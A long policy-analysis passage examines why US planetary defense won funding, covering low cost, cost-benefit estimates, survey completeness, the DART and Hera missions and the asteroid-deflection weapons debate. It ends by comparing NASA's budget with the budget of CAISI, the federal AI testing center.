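Although hosts helped determine when some of the money came, advocates had already planned how to spend it. Scientific American's *NASA to lead global asteroid response* reported that in October 2010 a NASA advisory task force recommended a planetary defense coordination office, a mission to test deflection and a budget of about $250 million a year. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut who had helped found B612, co-chaired the task force. NASA opened the office in 2016, flew the test in 2022 and exceeded the recommended budget in 2024.

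## Low cost

According to the third premise, low cost also helped planetary defense gain funding. "Low cost" can mean that a program needs few dollars, takes a small share of a larger budget, costs little compared with the losses it might prevent, or burdens nobody powerful enough to resist it. The asteroid search was cheap in all four ways when Congress ordered the 140-meter survey in 2005. By 2024 planetary defense cost almost $300 million a year and a $1.6 billion telescope was under construction, so the program's survival no longer depends on needing few dollars.

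### What each kind of cheapness could explain

Budget cutters have little reason to target a cheap program, which probably helped the asteroid search survive on about $4 million a year until 2009. Low cost can't explain the program's later growth, because it became more expensive as it grew. Nor does low cost reliably protect a program, since SETI was also cheap and was still cancelled.

Planetary defense takes a tiny share of NASA's total budget, but by 2024 it took about 11% of the planetary science budget, enough for scientists with rival missions to notice. A small share also doesn't protect a program from cuts that save little money. According to a feature in Longreads, the White House's 2026 proposal would have cut $3 million, or nearly 8%, from near-Earth object detection. The same proposal would have cut $3.4 billion from NASA science, so the asteroid cut made up less than a thousandth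 of the savings.

A low cost relative to the expected loss is a good reason to fund a program, but it explains the funding only if officials act on it. NASA had a favorable comparison of the two in 2003, but its spending on the asteroid search stayed flat for the rest of the decade.

The lack of organized opposition better explains the program's survival. Cataloging asteroids doesn't force any company to change a product, pay a fee or give up a market. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, by contrast, made shipowners pay for tankers with double hulls. Taxpayers fund planetary defense, which cost less than a dollar per American in 2024, and the companies most aware of the program earn money from it. Planetary scientists who wanted the money for other missions come closest to being a burdened group. They helped delay NEO Surveyor, but they have far less power in Congress than an industry protecting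 its profits. SETI burdened no industry either, however, so a lack of organized opposition makes a program easier to keep but doesn't remove the need for supporters.

### What $10 million, $50 million and $250 million would buy

In 2010 a National Research Council committee described what NASA could do at three levels of spending, each five times the one below. The committee had been looking for the "optimal" way to finish the 140-meter survey and develop a means of deflection, but decided that no definition of optimal would satisfy everyone, so it chose "somewhat arbitrary" levels.

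| Yearly budget | What it would pay for | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Existing surveys, asteroid radar and some research | Finishing the 140-meter survey on any timescale; any spacecraft |
| $50 million | All of the above, plus a ground-based facility to finish the survey by 2030 | A deflection test and, probably, a US space telescope |
| $250 million | A sturdier survey with backup on the ground or in space, plus a spacecraft to test deflection | Tests on more than one asteroid |

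At the lowest funding level, $4 million would go to telescope surveys and follow-up observations, $4 million to radar and $2 million to research. The total was this low only because other budgets kept the radar sites open. Without that support, the Arecibo telescope would have been about $10 million a year short, and Goldstone probably more.

By the committee's rough estimate, NASA would need the full $50 million for about four years, or the full $250 million for somewhat less than a decade. The committee had obtained independent cost estimates for the telescopes and missions, but considered them too unreliable at that early stage to use in its conclusions.

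NASA's total spending on planetary defense passed $50 million in 2017 and $250 million in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, the committee's top funding level was about $360 million by then, so the program still fell short of it. More importantly, the $4 million program that had survived so easily had less than half the budget of one that the committee thought could never finish the survey. It was cheap because it could do only a small part of the job.

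### NASA's cost-benefit estimates

NASA's study teams twice compared the cost of a better search with the losses it might prevent. In 2003 the first team estimated that undiscovered asteroids and comets would still cause an average of about 300 casualties a year worldwide after 2008, and that search systems costing $236 million to $397 million could reduce this to fewer than 30. In 2017 a second team estimated that the remaining risk in 2023 would be about 180 casualties a year and that a new search system would cost $750 million to $2 billion (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*).

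Such averages depend heavily on models of events nobody has observed. The 2003 team attributed 53% of the risk to tsunamis from ocean impacts, while the 2017 team attributed about 1% to tsunamis and 95% to the global climate effects of large impacts.

To put the losses in dollars, Stokes and colleagues used a value of a statistical life, the amount a government treats as worth spending to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $10.4 million in 2017 dollars. Since an asteroid could hit any country, the team used a worldwide average of $2.08 million, a fifth of the American figure, drawn from studies in richer and poorer countries. They added $1.77 million in property damage per death, based on records of nearly 5,000 natural disasters. Multiplying 180 casualties by the sum of the two gives $693 million a year, close to their total of $757 million.

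On these figures, most of the space telescopes in the study would repay their cost in their second or third year of operation. One was an infrared telescope the same size as NEO Surveyor and in the same location. Its benefits over five years came to $2.5 billion, 3.3 times its estimated cost. NEO Surveyor costs about twice that estimate, so, without adjusting for inflation, it would break even in the fourth year instead of the second.

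Choosing the telescope with the highest ratio of benefits to cost would have hardly improved on the existing ones. That telescope, a 2-meter one on the ground, had benefits over five years of almost 18 times its cost. But after ten years it would have eliminated only 64% of the risk from impacts too small to have global effects, compared with 61% for the existing telescopes and 87% for the infrared one.

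### Chevalier's calculation

The economist Judith Chevalier worked in the other direction, from what the United States had spent to the value it had apparently placed on an American life. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, was responding to Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), which uses the value of a statistical life to argue for very large spending against that danger. Chevalier wanted to know whether the government had ever paid such a price to avert a comparable catastrophe. The calculation has five steps:

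1. An impact that could bring down civilization has a chance of 1 in 700,000 a year, or about 1.4 in a million.
2. An impact that could destroy a city has a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year. The United States covers about 2% of Earth's surface, so the chance that it is hit is 1 in a million.
3. Together these make an annual risk of 2.4 in a million.
4. If NASA's work since 2015 has halved that risk, it has removed 1.2 in a million each year, or 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million people, this is 4,080 expected deaths averted.
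5. The work cost about $3 billion, which is roughly $0.75 million per death averted.

Jones's benchmark was $7.5 million per life, ten times as much. At that value, averting 4,080 deaths would justify spending $30.6 billion. Chevalier concluded that the United States and Europe both probably spend too little by their own standards. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, but estimates of what Europeans would pay to prevent a death are also about half the American level. Other countries spend almost nothing, although American and European work protects them too.

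A low cost per life shows that the money was well spent, but it doesn't show that the government should have spent more unless more money would have bought safety at a similar price. Chevalier assumes that it would, and acknowledges that the implied value of a life would be higher if later dollars bought less, or if DART had succeeded more than its planners expected.

Chevalier calls the halving in the fourth step a "back-of-the envelope guess". Survey completeness above 140 meters rose from 24% to 45% over roughly this period, so the searches removed only about 21% of the original risk from objects of this size. DART added some ability to deflect an asteroid, though nobody knows how much that lowers the risk. But the guess could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion, because the cost per life reaches the benchmark only if the true reduction was about 5%.

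Two other assumptions together matter more. Astronomers had found more than 90% of the kilometer-sized asteroids by 2011, according to Stokes and colleagues, so most of the danger to civilization was gone before Chevalier's ten years began. The calculation also multiplies the whole risk by 340 million people, which treats an asteroid that destroys one city as if it killed every American. The table uses 1 million deaths instead, which is still generous, because an impact that killed everyone within 20 kilometers would kill about 45,000 people at average US population density.

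| Inputs | Expected deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's | 4,080 | $0.74 million |
| Total cost of $2 billion | 4,080 | $0.49 million |
| Risk reduced by 5%, not 50% | 408 | $7.4 million |
| 90% of the risk to civilization already gone | About 1,940 | $1.5 million |
| City-scale impact kills 1 million | About 2,400 | $1.2 million |
| Both of the last two changes | About 250 | $12 million |
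| Both changes, with benefits lasting 30 years | About 740 | $4 million |
| Both changes, counting 8 billion people | About 5,900 | $0.5 million |

With only one correction, the cost per life stays far below the benchmark. Chevalier's total combines a risk to civilization with a risk to cities, and if only one shrinks, the other still accounts for thousands of expected deaths. With both corrections, the cost per life rises to about $12 million, and the United States no longer appears to be underspending.

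Chevalier's calculation also leaves out benefits abroad and benefits after the first ten years, which would lower the cost further. If the benefits last 30 years at no extra cost, the cost falls to $4 million. Including everyone on Earth lowers it to about $0.5 million, below even the worldwide value of $2.08 million that NASA's team used.

The team's own risk estimate provides another check. Halving 180 casualties a year for ten years would prevent 900, at $3.3 million each. That is more than the worldwide value of a life but less than the $3.85 million that includes property damage. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so counting only them raises the cost to about $78 million each, ten times Jones's benchmark. (The estimate is for 2023, so it understates the risk at the start of Chevalier's period.)

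Planetary defense is therefore clearly cheap relative to the expected loss only if the government counts losses abroad or in later decades. Congress may care about both, but a member who considered only American lives over the next ten years could reasonably think NASA was already spending enough.

### The volcano comparison

Large volcanic eruptions are a hard case for any explanation based on low cost. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, the volcanologist Michael Cassidy and the risk researcher Lara Mani argued that governments were ignoring a danger much more likely than an asteroid impact. The University of Birmingham's *Risk of volcano catastrophe ‘a roll of the dice’, say experts* summarizes their case. Traces of sulfur from past eruptions in ice cores suggest that a magnitude 7 eruption happens about once every 625 years, which makes the chance of one in the next century about one in six.

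Cassidy and Mani compared such an eruption with the impact of an asteroid 1 kilometer wide, which they thought would affect the climate in a similar way. They estimated that the eruption was hundreds of times more likely than all asteroid and comet impacts combined. Nesvorný and colleagues estimated that a kilometer-sized impact happens once every 640,000 years, which would make the eruption about 1,000 times more likely than an impact of that size.

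The two events may not be equally bad. The last magnitude 7 eruption, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about 1 degree. Crops failed, and famine, epidemics and violent unrest followed, but civilization did not collapse. Such eruptions are still a serious risk on average. If one killed 100,000 people every 625 years, the toll would average 160 deaths a year, close to the 180 annual casualties that NASA's team attributed to asteroids. This estimate leaves out deaths from famine and the growth of the world's population, which is now eight times what it was in 1815.

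Despite this, volcanoes have no program comparable to planetary defense. Countries monitor their own volcanoes, and the US Geological Survey runs several observatories, but Mani described a "severe lack of global financing and coordination" for a large eruption. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and only about a third of the resulting data reached the global database of volcanic unrest. Researchers know the locations of only a handful of the 97 largest eruptions of the past 60,000 years. Volcanologists have asked for a dedicated monitoring satellite for more than 20 years and sometimes depend on private companies for images.

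Like an asteroid search, better volcano monitoring with seismometers and one satellite would cost little, take a small share of a government's science budget, and harm no industry. Cassidy, posting online as MikeVolc, argued that even modest investment would "go a long way" because the area is so neglected. Volcanologists still don't have the satellite, which suggests that low cost alone is not enough to win funding.

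Low cost may still be necessary for funding, even if it isn't sufficient. The history of asteroid proposals offers some evidence for this, since the expensive plans of the early 1990s were never carried out, while a much cheaper search began in 1998. Volcanologists also face obstacles that have little to do with cost. An American telescope can search for asteroids that threaten any country, but monitoring Indonesia's volcanoes from the ground requires Indonesia's cooperation. Cassidy and Mani also complained that many people believe little could be done even if scientists knew a huge eruption was coming.

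### Cheapness as a sign of neglect

Critics of the asteroid program see its low cost as evidence that governments don't take the danger seriously. In *The Worst Case* (2022), the philosopher Joel Marks finds the program's growth impressive but objects that it still received less than 1% of NASA's budget. He thinks governments have concentrated on asteroids that could destroy a city, because those impacts are more likely, and have neglected the rare objects, around 10 kilometers wide, that could end civilization or cause human extinction.

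Marks relies on a calculation by Jason Matheny. Matheny assumes that 10 billion people are alive at any time, that humanity will otherwise last another 1,000 years, and that the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century is 1 in a million. Preventing that impact would save an expected 10 million years of life. A $20 billion defense system would then cost $2,000 per year of life if it worked perfectly, or $4,000, Matheny's figure, if it worked half the time. US health programs commonly treat a year of life as worth $100,000.

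The result depends on the chance of an impact. Ord puts the chance for asteroids above 10 kilometers at less than 1 in 150 million per century. At that rate, unless humanity lasts much longer than another 1,000 years, Matheny's system would cost at least $600,000 per year of life saved, well above what health programs pay.

Marks's best answer is that a comet from the outer solar system could come into view near Jupiter's orbit and reach Earth in less than a year, which is too little time to build a defense from scratch. Stokes and colleagues attributed only about 1% of the total impact risk to comets, but comets make up a larger share of the risk that remains once astronomers have cataloged the big asteroids. Marks wants a defense that keeps nuclear explosives ready for launch. Besides money, one obstacle is that nuclear arsenals are themselves a global danger, as Marks acknowledges.

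The critics also offer reasons why spending stays low. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to mental shortcuts and political forces. Chevalier suggests two possible reasons. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or they may want protection but be unable to judge whether the government is buying enough. The second fits the polling better. Only 9% of Americans in the Pew survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defense, but it is hard for voters to tell whether $40 million or $400 million is the right amount to spend on a danger they will probably never see. On this account, the search was cheap because few people were asking for more, and its low cost does little to explain how it won support.

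One argument for starting small is that a program has to exist before it can grow. By 2010 NASA had working search telescopes and a manager who knew what to do with more money. A National Research Council study then described three spending levels, so officials could see what larger budgets would achieve. Dreier credits the study with helping to lay the groundwork for the increases.

Starting small did not guarantee growth, though. The asteroid search stayed small for over a decade, and SETI also started small. Starting small also delayed the work, which helps explain why NASA missed the 2020 deadline for the 140-meter goal.

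## Measurable goals and a tested remedy

Congress gave the 140-meter goal a number and a 2020 deadline, so anyone can see that NASA missed it. According to the third premise, the program got funding because of this kind of concreteness, along with scientific support and low cost.

A concrete deliverable is a result that outsiders can check, with a measure, a target and a date. The NASA Office of Inspector General gave as an example of an effective goal NASA's aim to find 90% of near-Earth objects 140 meters or larger by 2020. Its example of a poor goal, taken from NASA's own planetary defense plan, was to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation on NEO preparation". NASA could claim to have met that goal by holding one extra meeting, and nobody could show that it had failed.

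### How astronomers estimate what they haven't found

Survey completeness is the number of objects found divided by the number that exist. Anyone can count the objects in the catalog, but astronomers have to estimate the total. They do it much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by checking how often they catch one they have caught before. Here is the method with made-up numbers:

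1. At the start of a year, the catalog lists 9,000 asteroids 140 meters or larger.
2. During the year, telescopes detect 1,000 objects of this size, both familiar and new.
3. Astronomers compare the orbits with the catalog and recognize 450 of them. The other 550 are discoveries.
4. If the telescopes are as likely to detect an object in the catalog as one outside it, the catalog holds about 450 out of every 1,000 objects, or 45%.
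5. The whole population is then 9,000 divided by 0.45, or 20,000.

The assumption in step 4 is the main source of bias. Some orbits bring an asteroid into easy view every few years, while others keep it far away or in the Sun's glare for decades. Asteroids that often come into easy view are more likely both to be in the catalog and to be detected again, so the method overestimates how complete the catalog is.

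Suppose that half of the 20,000 asteroids have easy orbits and half have hard ones. The catalog holds 7,000 of the easy ones and 2,000 of the hard ones, which is still 45% of the total. If the telescopes detect 10% of the easy asteroids and 2% of the hard ones, astronomers will see 1,200 asteroids, 740 of them already in the catalog. They will conclude that the catalog is 62% complete.

To correct for this, astronomers simulate the surveys on an artificial population of known size and calculate how far off the estimates based on repeat detections are. The correction depends on a model of asteroid orbits. Harris and Chodas (2021), in *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated*, switched to a substantially different model and got almost the same population estimates, which suggests the method is robust.

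Another difficulty is that the law defines its goal by asteroid size, while most search telescopes measure brightness. Astronomers usually convert brightness to size by assuming that an asteroid reflects 14% of the sunlight that hits it. In *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023) point out that asteroids reflect anywhere from 2% to 60%, and that about 40% of near-Earth objects of a given size reflect less than 10%. An asteroid that looks 140 meters wide on the usual assumption would be about 300 meters wide if it reflected only 3%, and at the same speed and density it would hit with ten times the energy.

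### The Spaceguard goal and the fall in estimated risk

Astronomers had found 90% of kilometer-sized objects by around 2010, according to Grav and colleagues, so NASA met the Spaceguard goal about two years late. *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset* (2025) puts the share at nearly 95%, and *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) gives a range of 90% to 95%.

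The discovery record supports these estimates without relying on a population model. Astronomers found 19 objects of this size in 2011 and only 4 in 2022, while annual discoveries of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes rose from 897 to 3,189. Discoveries of the large ones probably fell because astronomers had already found most of them.

The exact percentage is less certain. By 2023 the catalog held 853 asteroids bright enough to count as 1 kilometer wide, slightly more than the 830 that Nesvorný and colleagues estimate exist. Both figures can be right because some of the bright asteroids reflect more light than most and are less than 1 kilometer wide.

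Finding an asteroid lets astronomers calculate whether it will hit Earth, though it doesn't change whether it will. So far, their calculations show that none of the large ones they have found will hit in the coming century. The remaining risk comes from the objects nobody has found. If 90% of a group are found and turn out to be harmless, a tenth of the group's original risk remains, assuming the undiscovered ones are no more dangerous than the group's original average. Grav and colleagues cite an estimate that kilometer-sized objects accounted for about 90% of the total danger from asteroids. On that estimate, meeting the Spaceguard goal removed about four fifths of the total.

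The same reasoning applies to smaller objects. Nugent and colleagues calculated a 9.1 in 100,000 chance each year that an object 140 meters or larger hits Earth. If astronomers have found 45% of these objects and none is on course to hit, the yearly chance of an impact from the rest is about 5 in 100,000, or about one impact every 20,000 years.

A catalog entry is useful only if astronomers can find the object again. In 2023 they knew of 32,000 near-Earth asteroids but had observed almost half of them for less than a week. Grav and colleagues consider these "basically lost". Most are presumably small, since small asteroids are visible only briefly as they pass Earth.

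Estimates of average annual deaths from impacts have also fallen since the searches began. *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994), written when astronomers knew of only about 200 asteroids that crossed Earth's orbit, assumed that an impact would kill 1.5 billion people every 500,000 years, or an average of 3,000 a year. NASA's 2003 study estimated about 300 casualties a year from objects still undiscovered after 2008. The National Research Council's 2010 report put the average at 91 deaths a year, and NASA's 2017 study put the risk remaining in 2023 at 180 a year.

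The searches explain only part of this decline. Sagan and Ostro thought there were about 2,000 kilometer-sized asteroids, more than twice the current estimate, so their starting figure was probably too high. The increase from 91 to 180 must come from different assumptions about how often impacts happen and how they kill people, not from a growing danger, because astronomers kept finding asteroids throughout. Survey completeness is a better measure of NASA's progress than expected deaths because it doesn't depend on predicting the effects of disasters nobody has seen.

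### Progress toward the 140-meter goal

By April 2025 NASA had found an estimated 45% of near-Earth objects 140 meters or larger, half of the 90% the law had required by 2020. That share had risen by about 2 percentage points a year since 2014, and at that pace would reach 90% in the late 2040s.

*From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026), a paper from November, gives the most recent figure. At about 40%, it appears lower, but it counts only objects between 140 meters and 1 kilometer. Including larger objects, nearly all of which astronomers have found, would raise it by about 2 points. Other teams' estimates vary more widely.

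| Estimate | Objects counted | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, September 2014 | 140 meters or larger | 24% |
| Grav and colleagues, 2023 | 140 meters or larger, allowing for dark asteroids | 38% |
| NASA, April 2025 | 140 meters or larger | 45% |
| Two models cited by Nugent and colleagues, 2025 | Bright enough to be 140 meters on the usual assumption | 47% and 55% |
| *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*, 2026 | 140 meters to 1 kilometer | About 40% |

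Dark asteroids account for much of the disagreement. The 55% comes from Harris and Chodas's population estimate with the usual brightness cutoff. To include dark objects, Grav and colleagues counted asteroids up to 2.5 times fainter. By 2023, astronomers had found only about 34% of this larger group, whose total also comes from Harris and Chodas. The 38% in the table comes from Grav and colleagues' own simulation of past surveys. Mainzer leads NEO Surveyor and so has an interest in showing that existing surveys miss dark asteroids, but earlier infrared missions had already measured how common dark asteroids are.

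These estimates of how much NASA has found differ by up to 17 points, but all are far below 90%, so experts can agree that NASA missed the goal. That makes the goal precise enough for Congress to use.

Grav and colleagues calculated that the existing telescopes would have to find another 22,000 objects, including the fainter ones, to finish the search. At the recent rate of 731 a year, that would take 30 years, and probably longer, because the remaining asteroids are harder to see.

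NASA requires NEO Surveyor to find two thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids above 140 meters within five years, and aims for 90% in 12 years. If the telescope launches in late 2027 or the first half of 2028, NASA would reach 90% around 2040, two decades late. The Rubin Observatory in Chile could bring that date forward. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) estimates that Rubin's main survey will discover about 90,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes, five to six times as many as the Catalina Sky Survey had found by November 2024.

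### DART as an experiment

A survey can find an asteroid that will hit Earth, but preventing the impact requires a way to move it. DART tested the simplest method, crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid. A small change in an asteroid's speed can add up over years to enough distance for it to miss Earth.

The target was Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 meters wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatens Earth. Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos, and astronomers could time this from the ground by watching the pair's brightness dip as one asteroid passed in front of the other. Before the crash, NASA defined success as changing the time per orbit by at least 73 seconds.

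On September 26, 2022, DART hit Dimorphos nearly head-on. Telescopes on Earth, the Hubble and Webb space telescopes, and a small Italian spacecraft that DART had released beforehand recorded the impact or its debris (Luinstra, 2025, *Hera observes asteroids as DART reveals more about its destination*). The collision slowed the asteroid slightly, which tightened its orbit and shortened the period by 33 minutes. That was a change of almost 5% and about 27 times NASA's threshold.

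The spacecraft supplied only part of the push. In *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, Greenwood (2026) explains that the crash blasted rock and dust into space, which pushed the asteroid the other way, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. The mission's scientists estimated that Dimorphos gained about 3.6 times the momentum the spacecraft had brought, so the debris contributed more than twice as much as the spacecraft did. The multiple could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 4.9, because nobody knew the asteroid's mass.

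NASA set the threshold in advance, so it couldn't lower it afterward, but the threshold was easy to meet. The total push on the asteroid was 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone would have delivered. Without the extra push from ejected debris, the impact would still have shortened the orbit by roughly 9 minutes, more than seven times the required change. Meeting the threshold therefore mainly showed that DART could find and hit a small asteroid that no spacecraft had visited. The size of the extra push was the more useful scientific result, and NASA had set no target for it.

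### What Hera has found

The European Space Agency launched Hera in October 2024 to inspect the damage. Its camera first detected the asteroid pair from 236,500 kilometers away, according to ESA's *Destination in sight* (2026), and by November 7, 2026, it was photographing them from 29 kilometers.

Scientists had debated whether DART's impact left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or did neither. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reports that the side DART hit is now one flattened crater as wide as the asteroid. The boulder fields elsewhere look the same as in DART's last pictures. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few meters wide are orbiting the pair.

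Hera was still early in its study of the asteroid at the start of December 2026. The mission team planned to bring the spacecraft closer that month, moving carefully because of the boulders. In January 2027 it planned to release two small satellites to examine the asteroid's interior and surrounding dust. These measurements should help explain why the orbit changed so much. ESA expects them to make deflection a "potentially repeatable" technique, which implies that it isn't one yet.

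DART moved one asteroid, and the same method might work less well on another. A solid asteroid might throw off less rock and so get a smaller push, while a loosely held one might break into pieces that were still heading for Earth. Size limits the method even more. An asteroid 1 kilometer wide with the same density as Dimorphos would have about 290 times its mass, so the same strike would change its speed by only about 1/290 as much.

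NASA also chose its target years in advance and knew where it would be. A real threat might leave much less time, and nobody has tested how quickly a space agency could build and launch a spacecraft to intercept one. Other deflection methods are still untested, including a nuclear explosion, a beam of charged particles and a heavy spacecraft that would fly beside an asteroid and slowly pull it off course with its gravity.

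### The deflection dilemma

A technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one toward it. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces this idea to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made the best-known case for it in 1994. They argued for searching right away but waiting to develop any means of deflection:

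1. An impact that could destroy civilization has a chance of about one in a few thousand per century.
2. A thorough survey would probably find a threatening asteroid many decades before it hit, which leaves time to develop a defense. Waiting therefore costs almost nothing.
3. A country that can deflect asteroids can also aim them. Aiming is harder, but not by "orders of magnitude".
4. The chance that somebody misuses the technology is unknown, but probably much higher than the chance of a natural impact.
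5. Developing it early would therefore increase the total danger.

Sagan and Ostro calculated, for example, that nuclear explosions totaling about 60 megatons could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into Earth in 2070. Only about 100 kilometer-sized asteroids were known at the time, and one of those would come close enough to use as a weapon only about once a century. With a full catalog, an attacker might have to wait just a few years. Sagan and Ostro supported the survey anyway, although by their own reasoning it would identify asteroids that could be used as weapons.

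The argument returned to the press after DART, in the London Review of Books' *Paradoxes of planetary defence* and elsewhere. Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits* gives Sagan's estimate that the chance of anyone needing to deflect an asteroid in a given 50 years is about 1 in 10,000, and that the chance of misuse is almost certainly higher. The argument's weak point is that only the natural risk has a number. Sagan and Ostro cited Hitler and Stalin as evidence for the risk of misuse. Those examples show that a leader might want to kill on a vast scale, but not that one would choose an asteroid to do it.

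Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, thinks almost nobody would use an asteroid as a weapon. It is a poor weapon for a state because it would take months or years to arrive, everyone could see it coming, and it might devastate the attacker's own territory. It also works only once. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible could do so more cheaply with a biological weapon. Analysts at RAND, a research organization that often works for the US military, wrote that asteroid weapons "might be of only academic interest" to countries with nuclear arsenals.

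Founders Pledge also argues that defense is easier than attack. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss Earth, while an attacker has to aim it at Earth, and other countries could push it away again before it arrived. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a footnoted version of the same essay, credits the point about aiming to James Oberg, an advocate of planetary defense. Sagan and Ostro had already granted that aiming an asteroid at Earth was harder than making it miss, so the dispute is over how much harder, and neither side gives a figure.

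The argument about cheaper weapons is more convincing because it holds even if aiming is easy, but it could weaken over time. Founders Pledge accepts that the danger may grow if people settle other parts of the solar system, since a colony on Mars could bombard Earth without harming itself.

DART itself added little to the danger. It was a single unarmed spacecraft that could nudge a small asteroid, whereas Sagan and Ostro were thinking mainly of steering a large one with a series of nuclear explosions, each followed by careful tracking. Their argument for waiting is also weaker for comets from the outer solar system, which may give only a few months' warning. They acknowledged this, but thought a defense against those comets was unaffordable and would introduce new, even less acceptable risks.

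### Whether concrete results brought in money

NASA began its asteroid search 24 years before anyone had tried to move an asteroid, so the program didn't need a tested remedy to get started. Having one still seems like an advantage when a program asks for money.

DART's success has not led to another deflection test either, and it has brought in little identifiable funding. NASA committed to NEO Surveyor two months after the impact, but it had been planning the telescope for years, and the commitment included a delay of about two years. The promise of a clear result may have helped DART win approval, along with the support of the laboratory that built it.

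NASA's progress toward its asteroid survey goals probably didn't decide how much money it got. The search for kilometer-sized asteroids went well in the 2000s, but its funding stayed flat. NASA then fell far behind on the 140-meter goal, and its budget grew anyway.

Measurable goals may have helped in another way, by showing how much work was left. In 2020 the Inspector General's auditors could tell NASA to request enough money to finish the survey because the law defined what finishing meant. Two years later, Congress told NASA to prioritize NEO Surveyor and to report every year until it reached the 90% goal. When the White House tried to cut the telescope's funding that year, supporters could argue that a delay would put NASA further past its legal deadline. People still had to use the goal to press for funding, since it brought in no new money at first.

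Vague goals are much less useful to supporters. NASA's 2023 planetary defense plan has eight goals, and the auditors found little or no way to track progress on four of them. These included improving detection and developing deflection technology, the two areas where NASA had achieved the most. Officials agreed that many of the goals were ambiguous, and they didn't know how to measure them. Some offices didn't know the plan gave them any responsibilities. Several of the plan's tasks began with "continue to", so NASA could complete them without changing what it was already doing.

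The plan shows that NASA's concrete results came from specific laws and missions, and that the agency didn't set equally specific goals for the rest of the program. It can't show that vagueness costs a program money, because it came out after most of the budget growth. International coordination and staffing are hard to express as a percentage, so a program that relies on measurable goals may neglect them.

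A goal that NASA can reach also gives Congress a natural point to stop paying. The Spaceguard search avoided such a stopping point because Congress set the 140-meter goal in 2005, three years before the first deadline. NEO Surveyor could bring the 140-meter survey close to completion, and NASA's projections show planetary defense funding falling sharply once the telescope is in orbit. The yearly reports to Congress will end when NASA reaches the survey's 90% target.

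Meeting the 140-meter goal would still leave many asteroids to find. Astronomers have discovered only about 10% of those between 45 and 140 meters wide, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*. Many asteroids in this range could destroy a city, but none counts toward the goal.

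## Whether AI safety could win similar backing at a similar price

Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for fiscal 2026. In the same law, it gave up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

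CAISI is an office that runs tests, so NASA's asteroid surveys and related work are a fairer comparison than the NEO Surveyor telescope. The surveys and related work receive about $41 million a year, roughly four times as much as CAISI, and the White House has proposed closing about half of that gap. NEO Surveyor received at least 30 times as much as CAISI, but it is a $1.6 billion spacecraft in its most expensive years of construction.

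### CAISI's budget

The $10 million comes from the explanatory statement in which House and Senate leaders set out how agencies should divide the money. The statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million of that to expanding the work through CAISI. NIST therefore had to spend at least $55 million on AI but could have given CAISI less than $10 million. Section 4 of the bill, published by GovInfo, gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as one written by a House-Senate conference committee. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, a summary from Senate Democrats, lists NEO Surveyor's $300 million among the highlights and does not mention CAISI.

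The White House wants to more than double CAISI's budget for 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the center's existing funding at $11 million and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, gives the total as $28 million. The increase would raise NIST's total AI budget from $56 million to $73 million and pay for 34 new positions.

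This was the only program increase in a request that would otherwise shrink the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) shows NIST's funding falling from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that drop comes from ending one-time projects that members of Congress had added, but the cut is still 28% without them. The White House also proposed cutting $29.5 million from quantum science and $20.4 million from biotechnology. It had similarly spared the NEO Surveyor telescope while trying to halve NASA's science budget.

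Congress has been supportive but has proposed less money. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, less than the White House wanted for 2027 alone. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment.

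The House spending bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House requested, so any increase for CAISI would have to take money from other research. The Senate proposes $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The two chambers had not agreed on final amounts by the start of December.

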